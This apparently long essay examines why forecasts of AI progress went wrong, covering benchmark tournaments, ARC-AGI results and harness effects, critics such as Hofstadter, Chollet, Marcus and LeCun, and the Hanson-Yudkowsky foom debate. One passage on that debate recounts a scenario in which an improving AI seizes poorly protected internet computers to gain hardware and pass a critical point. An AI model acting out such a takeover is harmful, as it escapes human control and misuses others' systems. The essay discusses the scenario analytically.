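These estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. METR (2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without it, and Dubach adds that 30 to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR thought it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but regarded its data as "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*, 2026). People who expected a speed-up in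 early 2025 may therefore have been wrong mainly about when it would come.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis that Open Philanthropy also published, offers broader evidence. Forecasters in the contest underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power, the number of relevant publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. These errors cancelled out, so the analysis finds no bias across all the questions together.

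Changes to forecast dates are weaker evidence because the events have not happened yet. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later.

### Low base rates

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. If most quantities change slowly and dramatic events are rare, it is usually accurate to give dramatic events a low probability. Predicting no change did well in the 2022 tournament for this reason, and a superforecaster who relied on that rule would have lost accuracy mainly on AI.

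The errors more plausibly came from comparing AI benchmarks with the wrong things than from general caution, since the same superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was. One reader of Steinhardt's 2022 post suggested looking at how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks once researchers started working on them. On LAMBADA, a language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. One example proves little, especially since people remember the benchmarks that improved quickly. But anyone could collect the first few years of results from many benchmarks and check whether forecasts based on them would have been more accurate than the contestants' forecasts.

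If so, the fault was an auxiliary assumption about which past cases resemble AI, and a forecaster could correct it without changing her view of intelligence. AI models seem to make a similar mistake. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that six models predicted scientific advances would come later than they did, by about 5 to 36 months on average. However, the test used advances that had actually happened, which makes any cautious forecaster look late.

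### Benchmarks that measure less than their names suggest

Someone who doubts that AI will soon be good at mathematics may predict a low score on the MATH benchmark. If a model can score well without being good at mathematics in general, the forecast fails even though the doubt may be right. This would help explain why AI has scored higher on tests than expected but has been less useful than expected. Flawed benchmarks complicate this explanation, because leaked answers raise scores but faulty tests can lower them.

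The rules of a benchmark also affect what it measures. The 69.6% score on MATH in 2023 was for models without a calculator. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. One commenter argued that with such tools, many contest problems test only whether the model can write a short program that tries every possible answer.

The olympiad result is hard to explain in this way. The olympiad's problems are new each year, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and a gold medal takes several full solutions. Yet this was the outcome both groups had thought least likely. If a narrow benchmark is also easier to master, people who knew its limits should have predicted a high score.

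The explanation fits the errors about usefulness better. The developers in METR's study were working on projects they knew well, where an AI had less to add than it would on an unfamiliar problem. In any case, progress on tests and effects on the economy are partly separate questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about the economic effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because of how fast they expect AI to improve.

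To test this explanation, researchers could ask forecasters to predict how the same models will do on a benchmark, on new problems of the same kind, and on a sample of ordinary work. If the forecasts are too low only on the benchmark, it probably measures something narrower than the forecasters assumed. If they are also too low on the new problems, the forecasters underestimated the ability itself.

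### Faster spending

Perhaps forecasters understood how AI improves, and their forecasts were wrong because they underestimated one input, the amount companies would spend on it.

The Metaculus results count against this, because forecasters there overestimated computing power and still underestimated benchmark scores. AI therefore improved more than they expected with less computation than they expected, unless the questions about computing missed the models that set the records. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast also counts against it, because it was close on spending but far too low on algorithmic progress.

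Spending still accounts for some of the progress. Steinhardt concluded that MMLU scores had risen by 2023 mainly because models were larger, and that he had slightly underestimated how much this would help. But his forecast already assumed larger models, so they explain only a small error in it.

Data from the 2022 tournament would allow a better test. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the participants' forecasts with the inputs of an Epoch AI model, which uses the computation needed for AI to transform the economy to estimate when that will happen. Someone could now compare the same forecasts with what happened to see whether the participants who were most accurate about computation were also most accurate about MATH and MMLU. If they were not, faster spending is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

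### A wrong theory of learning systems

Some forecasters may have held a core theory that systems trained on text cannot follow long chains of reasoning. They would have expected low scores on MATH and no olympiad gold for a long time. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" made a weaker claim in 2021, that scores were rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would require better algorithms. Minerva's result did not refute that claim, because it also depended on extra mathematical training and better ways of getting answers from the model.

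We would expect someone who keeps such a theory to go on making forecasts that are too low, even with the right inputs. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 and the 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI examined were much better than the Hypermind forecasts of 2021, which suggests that many forecasters could improve by taking recent results into account. This improvement is only weak evidence that forecasters don't hold a wrong theory, because a person can extend a trend that her theory says should stop. The panel's 2030 date for an 8-hour horizon suggests that many experts still expect a slowdown.

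The contests provide little evidence about this, because they graded probabilities and not theories. Superforecasters and experts differ in what they know, how they work and what they think AI can learn, so the experts' lead on the AI questions doesn't show that they had a better theory. Forecasters' written explanations would help. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of them in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty.

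Researchers could sort the panel's forecasters by the limits they expected learning systems to have, using only what they wrote before the outcomes were known, and then compare those who had predicted similar amounts of computation and used similar base rates. If the forecasters who expected a limit on reasoning consistently underestimated progress on reasoning tasks but not on other tasks, their theory would be the most likely cause. If those who expected no such limit missed by the same amount, the cause would be something both groups shared.

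## What was wrong when a machine passed a test thought to need general intelligence?

A forecaster who expects AI to fail at a task usually believes that the task requires a certain ability (the requirement claim) and that machines of a certain kind lack that ability (the limit claim). If both claims are true, those machines will not do the task.

In the translation example, the forecaster's core theory was a limit claim about hand-written rules, and her auxiliary assumption was a requirement claim about translation. To find out which was false, she has to look at what else the program can do. If it understands the novel, it should also be able to explain why a character lied and notice that a chapter is missing. If it relies on a trick that works only for translation, it should fail at both.

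Suppose she thinks the two explanations are equally likely and chooses three further tasks that seem to need understanding. She gives a program that understands an 80% chance of doing each task, and a program that uses a trick a 10% chance. Three failures would then favour the trick by about 91 to 1, and three successes would favour understanding by 512 to 1. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but one trick might work on all three. Each task also rests on its own claim that it requires understanding. She should therefore choose tasks that differ as much as possible, and choose them before she sees any results.

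The machine may also not be the kind she had in mind. If the programmers had added a component that learns from examples, the translation would refute neither claim. This complicates most of the recent cases, because developers keep changing how they build AI systems.

### Chess as the core of intellect

Several of the first AI researchers believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour, and could then apply the same principles to other problems. This account comes from a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy.

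Herbert Simon, one of these researchers, forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also helped design a program that imitated a grandmaster's thinking. Computers took forty years to succeed, and the one that did, IBM's Deep Blue, worked mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves.

Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, winning the opening game but losing the match. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted New York Times report, collected reactions. Simon admitted that he had not expected computers to match people by brute force. He had thought they would need selectivity, a sense of where to look for an answer. But Deep Blue's software also discarded useless moves, and he was willing to call what it did thinking. John Searle compared it to a pocket calculator. He considered chess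 mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and each position has a best move.

Simon and Searle saw the same games, so the games could not settle their disagreement. Deep Blue's lack of any other abilities is more informative. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, points out that it could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. Evidently, it could play chess well without understanding the game. One can still use "thinking" broadly enough to cover Deep Blue, as Simon did, but the early researchers were wrong to expect the principles behind a chess champion to carry over to other problems.

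Their mistake was natural, because people do need their minds to play chess. Time's *How Hard Is Chess?* points out that nobody can add without using their mind either, but when a calculator adds, we conclude that addition can be done without a mind. A person who is good at one mental task can usually do many others, since she uses the same brain for all of them. But engineers can build a machine for one task alone, so what people need for a task is weak evidence about what a machine will need.

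In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits to a failed forecast. After the 1996 match he told his students that computers would not challenge the best players for many years, but Kasparov lost the rematch in May 1997. McDermott also noticed many people rushing to explain that Deep Blue was not intelligent. Some of them proposed a harder test. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, Selmer Bringsjord argued that chess had been too easy, because it reduces to mathematical operations, and that the true test was the ability to create, for example by writing fiction. He may have been right, but this was another claim about what requires intelligence, and people had been just as sure about chess.

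### Hofstadter on chess and music

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. He thought real intelligence depended on being able to step outside a task and view it as a whole, and that a program with this ability would not stay confined to chess. Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and chess champion, had also persuaded him that experts rely on recognising patterns, and that programs without this ability would never match them.

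A program that only plays chess lacks general intelligence almost by definition, so the limit claim could hardly be false, and the forecast depended on the requirement claim. Hofstadter gave up the requirement claim in February 1996, fifteen months before Deep Blue won a match. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said a player can bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

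Davis agreed that events had disproved the forecast, but thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" about the power of abstraction. His evidence was that Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game to find and exploit Deep Blue's weaknesses. Deep Blue beat Kasparov little more than a year later. Davis had already argued that even if a later program beat everyone at chess, a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who cannot. This defence keeps Hofstadter's core theory intact, but it means that chess can no longer test it.

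Hofstadter now applied the requirement claim to music and literature, which he said required a soul, though he already had reason to doubt this. In *Sounds Like Bach*, an essay in Outlook India, he describes how in spring 1995 he found a Chopin-style mazurka by a program called EMI and played it with "mounting confusion and surprise". The composer David Cope had written EMI to analyse a composer's works, find the patterns that made them recognisable, and recombine the parts into a new piece. When Hofstadter had one mazurka by EMI and one by Chopin played at the Eastman School of Music, many of the teachers there mistook EMI's for the real Chopin.

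UC Santa Cruz's *Can Computers Compose?* (1996), which announced a debate between the two men, quotes Hofstadter as wondering whether composing was as deep as he had always imagined. If it wasn't, that would again mean giving up the requirement claim. But he also thought EMI lacked a "motivating core" that comes from human emotion and desire. About 25 years after his book appeared, he wrote that he was still not quite sure what to make of his speculation about music.

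His uncertainty was reasonable. Deep Blue found its own moves, whereas EMI recombined pieces by great composers, so some of the depth listeners heard may have been Chopin's. Cope answered that human composers also mostly recombine sounds they have heard. A program that wrote moving music in its own style would have been a better test.

### Hofstadter on language models

Hofstadter next criticized OpenAI's language model GPT-3. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* describes nonsense questions that he and a colleague asked it in 2022. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts.

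Hofstadter inferred from GPT-3's failure that it lacked an ability, but the claim that a task requires an ability does not justify that inference. He had to assume instead that anything with concepts would have rejected the questions. Commenters on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* compared GPT-3 to a student bluffing through an exam, who thinks a question makes no sense but assumes that the teacher wants an answer. Several of them told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense, and it often did, but the results were mixed. In one trial it gave the same reply when asked how large a real person's childhood home was, as though it could not distinguish nonsense from a fact it didn't know. Another commenter got better results by having GPT-3 produce 20 answers to each question and keeping the best.

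One commenter defended Hofstadter by pointing out that the instruction makes the task much easier. If only 1 in 10,000 ordinary questions is nonsense, a reader needs evidence favoring nonsense by about 40,000 to 1 to become 80% sure that a question is nonsense. A reader who has been warned and starts at 1 in 3 needs evidence of only 8 to 1. Crude clues could supply that, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same sentence. GPT-3's success after a warning is therefore only weak evidence that it had concepts. Later in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reportedly handled Hofstadter's examples without any warning. This is stronger evidence against his claim of a limit, although OpenAI's further training may simply have made the model more likely to challenge a question.

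*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces part of a 2023 interview in which Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought human-level AI was possible in principle, but had expected it to take hundreds of years. The design of language models surprised him most. They are feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction, and he would never have thought that one could produce deep thinking. He also wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had believed when he wrote his books.

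This time he gave up a claim about what machines cannot do. He had said that chess requires no thought, but he did not say the same of poetry and difficult questions. His different response is easy to justify, because Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, while a single language model could translate, write verse and answer questions on most subjects. A separate shortcut for each of these tasks is much less plausible than a single shortcut for chess.

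Hofstadter may have conceded too much. As a reader of the interview pointed out, a language model adds each word it produces to its input and then runs again. Signals travel one way while it computes a word, but the text carries results from one run to the next. Hofstadter could have kept his belief that deep thinking needs loops and given up only his belief that language models have none. Another reader thought the loop through the text was very narrow, like writing down one's thoughts and rereading them. Researchers could investigate this by comparing a model's answers to hard problems when it can write out intermediate steps with its answers when it has to respond at once.

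In The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth*, Hofstadter objects to treating systems with no experience of the world outside text as reliable authorities on that world. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus published a later letter in which Hofstadter replied to a reader who believed an AI had become conscious. Hofstadter saw nothing in the reader's examples that resembled genuine thinking, and wrote that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, including suffering and joy. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 interview, where he said that GPT-4 seemed to have something that merited the word "I".

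His claim about the limits of machines may now be mainly about consciousness. He already allowed in 2022 that a system combining language with perception and action might one day form genuine concepts, but he insisted that it would not be conscious until it knew itself as well as people know themselves. This version of the claim implies very little about what machines will be able to do, so new abilities can hardly refute it.

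### Chollet's definition and the first two ARC tests

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. By this definition, no amount of skill at a familiar task demonstrates intelligence. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares using a skill to travelling on an existing road network, and intelligence to building roads to new places. Deep Blue had great skill at chess but almost no intelligence by Chollet's definition, because engineers had supplied its skill and it could not acquire another.

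Chollet's ARC tests therefore use unfamiliar problems. In ARC-AGI-1, published in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Rules vary from problem to problem, so memorised answers should help little. The requirement claim was that solving these problems requires the ability to learn from a few examples. The limit claim was that language models would not gain this ability just by getting larger and training on more text.

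For four years the results were consistent with both claims. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that o3 showed an ability, never seen before in GPT models, to adapt to new tasks, and that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating.

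Unlike Hofstadter after Deep Blue, Chollet did not say that the test could be passed without the ability. He accepted that o3 had at least some of it. His limit claim survived in a narrower form, because o3 did extra reasoning on each problem, and so was not just a larger model trained on more text. (OpenAI had also trained it on the public ARC problems, so it had practised the format.)

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second test, aimed at reasoning systems like o3. Its problems require combining several concepts in new ways. GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 scored 0%, and o3 scored 1 to 2%. Such a sharp drop on similar problems suggests that o3 had less of the ability the first test was meant to measure than its score implied, or that the first test required less of that ability than Chollet thought.

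*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, makes a new claim about the limits of current models: their reasoning is "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning they reason well only about the kinds of problem their training covered. The report also describes the success of refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution using feedback. Some networks with only 7 million adjustable numbers and no prior training on large datasets achieved competitive results.

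### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the third test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions. The AI has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its actions. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% in May 2026. If the claim about knowledge coverage is correct, we would expect scores this low.

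In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two much higher scores. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and carries information from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these figures:

| Harness | What carries over between moves | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
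| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The two scores matter to Chollet's theory because his definition is about how efficiently a system learns. Someone who forgot most of her reasoning after every move would learn a game slowly, however quick she was at spotting rules. The points Astra lost on the Standard harness may therefore reflect poor memory rather than a poor ability to learn. Anyone who infers from a low score that a model cannot learn new games is assuming that the harness doesn't obscure that ability.

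The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so a large part of the benefit probably came from the condensed history of earlier play. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% less text and was more than three times as fast with the adapter.

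Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter contains information about the games, so it would be hard to argue that the adapter, rather than Astra, solved them. Astra's 99.9% is still a poor basis for comparing models. Many reports compare it with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol used the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

OpenAI had already complained that the harness hid what Sol could do. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed and beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. Neighbouring tasks like these help to separate the two claims, although both games belong to series that people have written about at length. ARC Prize preferred a simple harness because it makes a model's shortcomings easier to see and comparisons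 fairer. Both positions are reasonable, because a harness can rank models fairly and still be a bad guide to whether a model lacks an ability altogether.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software project Strands Agents, makes a similar claim about a different model. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had an official score of 30.16%, solved every level with the project's own harness. If this is correct, a weaker model than Astra had much of the ability to learn these games, and the official scores made the improvement look more sudden than it was.

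The number of actions Astra took is more informative than either of its scores. It used fewer than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which left it little room for blind trial and error. ARC Prize observed it turning the games into compact sets of logical rules, written in a shorthand it developed itself. But Chollet's definition also accounts for past practice, so Astra's quick learning would be less impressive by his standard if OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar games. Outsiders would need a detailed record of the training to know whether it had.

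### Was each new test a correction or a retreat?

By November 2026 the best models had nearly perfect scores on all three tests, while others did well on the first two and failed the third. ARC Prize's *Results* includes these:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
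| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

The bottom three rows support Chollet's decision to make a third test, because they suggest that a system can infer a rule from examples chosen for it and still be unable to discover rules by exploring. However, the harness may account for part of the gap, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness.

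The timing of the tests also supports Chollet. He was already preparing ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, when the best reasoning systems scored 1 to 2% on ARC-AGI-2. If he had thought of each new test only after models passed the last one, it would have looked like a retreat. The timing of ARC-AGI-2 is less reassuring because it came out after o3 had succeeded on ARC-AGI-1, but o3 did poorly on it, which showed that it was a different challenge.

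Like Chollet in 2024, ARC Prize credited the machine with the ability the test was meant to detect, and still held that passing requires that ability. It described Astra as having this ability: the model turns unfamiliar environments into rules and needs fewer actions than people.

The claims about limits have done worse. After o3, the first had to be narrowed to models that do no extra reasoning. The claim about knowledge coverage, published in January 2026, now holds only if the leading models' training covered games like those in ARC-AGI-3. It may have, but the claim can't be refuted if any success counts as proof that the training covered the problem. Chollet could make the claim testable by naming kinds of problem that he thinks current training does not cover and forecasting models' scores on them. His view would gain support if models failed until developers trained them on the new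 format, and lose support if they succeeded as soon as the test appeared.

### Marcus and LeCun

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since before the rise of large language models that neural networks learn patterns from examples but don't reliably form abstract rules that apply to every case. He thinks dependable reasoning requires explicit symbols and rules as well. He therefore predicts that larger models will keep making elementary mistakes, especially on cases unlike their training data. In the World Science Festival conversation *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he discusses his view that the field is quietly abandoning the idea that scale is enough and compensating in other ways.

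The disagreement is partly about which machines count. If a language model solves a problem by writing and running a computer program, Marcus can treat this as support because programs manipulate symbols, while his critics can call it a success for language models. Astra's shorthand fits Marcus's requirement claim, since the model reasoned with logical rules. But it counts against a claim that neural networks cannot learn to do this because, according to ARC Prize, the model came up with the shorthand itself.

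Some critics reply that the mistakes Marcus finds in one model tend to disappear in the next. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, gave a 97% chance that before 2030 someone would release a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better than the current best (quoted in Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Douglas Hofstadter*). This forecast hardly tests Marcus's theory, because he can expect models to improve and still expect them to be unreliable. If Marcus had put the chance at 90%, the forecast's success would favour Alexander by less than 1.1 to 1.

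Marcus offered Elon Musk a more informative bet in 2022. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do at least three of five things: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The variety is useful because a single trick is unlikely to work for all five. But a robot could fail in the kitchen because of clumsy hands, which would reveal little about its reasoning. The bet also needs to define "reliably", since a system that usually succeeds is compatible with Marcus's theory.

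Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, gives different reasons. He argues that people and animals learn most of what they know about the physical world by seeing and acting, and that text leaves much of it out. In a 2022 interview he gave the example of an object resting on a table. If someone pushes the table, the object moves with it, but this is so obvious that nobody writes it down. He said even a future "GPT-5000" would not learn it from text. He also thinks planning requires a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions, and that language models lack one.

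Later language models answered this question correctly. One explanation is that LeCun's auxiliary assumption was wrong, and text does contain the information indirectly, in many descriptions of people moving furniture. LeCun could instead say that a model can answer in words without grasping the physics, but he would then have to give up the claim that answering requires that grasp, as Hofstadter gave up a similar claim about chess. A better test would be to give the model a robot and unfamiliar objects to handle.

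LeCun has another argument, about accumulating errors. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake with probability e at each word, and that mistakes are independent. The chance that an answer of n words contains no mistake is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each word has an independent 0.1% chance of being a mistake, a model has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 words without one, and a chance of under 1% for 5,000 words. The argument implies that models will be very bad at long tasks. Critics reply that a model can notice a mistake and correct it. If it corrects nine out of ten, the chance that 5,000 words contain no uncorrected mistakes rises to 61%. The growth in METR's time horizons suggests that something like this happens in software, where a model can run its code to see whether it works. It is weaker evidence about tasks where mistakes are hard to notice.

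In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. The forecast has a deadline, but its outcome may be hard to judge. If the leading systems of 2030 use a network trained on text, video and physical actions, LeCun could say the field had moved on from language models, while his critics could say it had extended them. He could avoid this dispute by specifying now which features would make him stop calling a system a language model.

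## How can rival theories be compared when both made errors?

A theory that produced a failed forecast may still be better than its rivals, which have often failed too. To compare two theories, we need to know which forecasts each produced and how surprising the actual outcomes were under each theory. An early dispute about AI shows that the forecasters' reputations are a poor substitute for this information.

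### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

In the 1950s and 1960s, a careful observer would have trusted the organisers of the Dartmouth project over Hubert Dreyfus. The organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed an early mass-produced computer for IBM. Their proposal was also better than its reputation. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the organisers divided the problem into parts, recognised that exhaustive search was inefficient and offered simple models of some of the difficulties. Computers could already do mathematics that had once required highly skilled people, and nobody had a strong reason to think parsing an English sentence would be harder.

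Dreyfus had no background in AI, and his 1965 paper compared the field to alchemy. But he correctly forecast that the optimism of the time would fade, and that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth forecasts should, by all reasonable measures, have been much more reliable than his, but were less reliable. They don't recommend trusting outsiders in general, since most outsiders are wrong.

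Dreyfus's success with the first of these forecasts is only weak evidence for his theory of the mind. He had noticed that AI research kept making early progress, raising hopes and then stalling, and anyone could have predicted that the pattern would continue. Suppose the disappointment had an 80% chance if his theory was true, and a 70% chance if it was false and AI was merely harder than its enthusiasts thought. His success would then multiply the odds on the theory by only 1.14.

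The forecast about language depended much more on his theory. He thought that people rely on context and unconscious processes, and that computers worked very differently. Armstrong and colleagues say he was right about ambiguity because he had identified the actual obstacle.

But Dreyfus also concluded that digital computers might be near their limit, and that researchers would eventually need non-digital machines. By 2014, digital computers could beat everyone at chess and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which is full of ambiguous clues. Language models have since weakened his conclusion further by learning to handle ambiguity from examples. Nobody wrote rules for this, so his account of the difficulty may still be right about hand-written rules, but he was wrong to extend it to every digital machine.

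The Dartmouth organisers also had a theory, which held up better than their schedule. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. One disappointing summer hardly tested this. Today's models can use language and solve many of the problems the organisers had in mind, but nobody had to describe precisely how people do these things. The organisers were right that digital machines could do them, which Dreyfus had doubted. But it was much harder than the organisers thought, as Dreyfus had said it would be.

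### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake everyone else. Yudkowsky called this "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, and some later writing.

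Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mainly on architecture, and that a few deep insights might be enough to turn the AI of 2008 into a superhuman one. Such an AI could rewrite its own code, and each improvement would help it find the next. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which makes the total return grow exponentially, whereas spending the interest makes it grow in a straight line. He expected self-improvement either to peter out quickly or to explode, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. An explosion would take weeks or hours and could happen inside a single system. He also guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, though he admitted he had "no real numbers" behind this.

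Hanson thought intelligence was mostly content, meaning a vast number of facts, skills and small improvements. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart planned to use the team's tools to build better tools, much as Yudkowsky's AI would, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

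Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow far faster. He based this on earlier jumps in growth, when humans, farming and industry appeared. But he expected the gains to spread through the whole economy, because competitors would share standards and copy each other. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that those earlier jumps form a reliable pattern, because a different climate or less coal in Europe could easily have changed their dates.

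Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about more than one might expect. Hanson listed factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead of its competitors, such as leaks of information and how much depends on a few crucial design choices. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several more, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement, which he thought was among the most important.

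### The 2023 scoring

In 2023 a pseudonymous blogger searched the roughly 700 pages of the debate for claims that later events had tested. For each claim, the blogger considered whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened. This is an informal likelihood ratio, and it does not require the rival share r because it compares only two theories.

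Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts into a database by hand. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if content mattered as much as its founder thought. Yudkowsky considered almost all of it bogus. He suggested replacing the English names in the database with meaningless symbols to see what the program could still do. He argued that Deep Blue would play chess just as well after such a change, but Cyc would be left with only a little mathematics and logic. The leading AI systems of 2023 did not need Cyc. Hanson had already conceded in 2011 that it might have too little content or the wrong format, so he could keep his view that content matters.

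Yudkowsky also did better on brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running the copy on a computer. Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely than not to arrive before AI that people had programmed, while Yudkowsky expected AI first. By 2023 AI was much closer and emulation seemed as distant as ever. The blogger gave Yudkowsky only a little credit for this, because both men were very uncertain about timing.

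Hanson did better on whether AIs could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky argued that even two AIs with the same design would, in effect, develop concepts in different languages. Hanson expected designs to become more alike as the field matured, which would make sharing easier. Designs did converge on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. The blogger noted that people often reuse part of one trained network in another, and can merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their internal numbers.

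Some commenters would have given this point to Yudkowsky. They argued that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, and that averaging models works only if they started from the same weights and went through the same early training. Another commenter replied that hobbyists were transferring skills by training small models on GPT-4's answers. But training on answers is more like one person learning from another's essays than two minds exchanging concepts directly, so it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

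The blogger also sided with Hanson on whether algorithms would be shared. Yudkowsky had expected an AI's improvements to stay with that AI, but a better transformer helps with speech, text and images, and many developers can use it. One commenter suspected that the blogger had misread Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that modifies itself, but people had made nearly all of the improvements that had spread by 2023.

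Hanson's most important success was in predicting the role of computing power. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more, while Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously". AlexNet, which began the deep-learning boom in 2012, did well largely because its designers used graphics chips to train a much bigger network. Over the next eight years, the computation used for training doubled about every six months.

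One commenter challenged this with a thought experiment. Researchers in 2008 might have invented the transformer sooner if they had been sent modern chips, but they would probably have got far even with their own hardware if they had been sent the paper that introduced the transformer. Another commenter pointed out that a laptop can run a trained language model, though others replied that such models were much weaker and that training them still took far more hardware.

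Yudkowsky later attributed the heavy use of computing power to the limited abilities of researchers, who had not found better algorithms. This could be true, but the explanation would fit any amount of computing power equally well. A better defence would have been that he expected computing power to matter a great deal, but only after someone had found roughly the right algorithm. In one of his 2008 scenarios, an AI that is improving slowly takes over poorly protected computers on the internet, and the extra hardware pushes it past a critical point.

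The blogger left open whether AI would need the knowledge people have accumulated, and whether it would come from a few deep insights and have a simple design. Overall, the blogger thought Hanson had done slightly better, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

### How much depends on the choice of items

The blogger didn't assign numbers. Suppose we use these invented likelihood ratios:

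| Item | Favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
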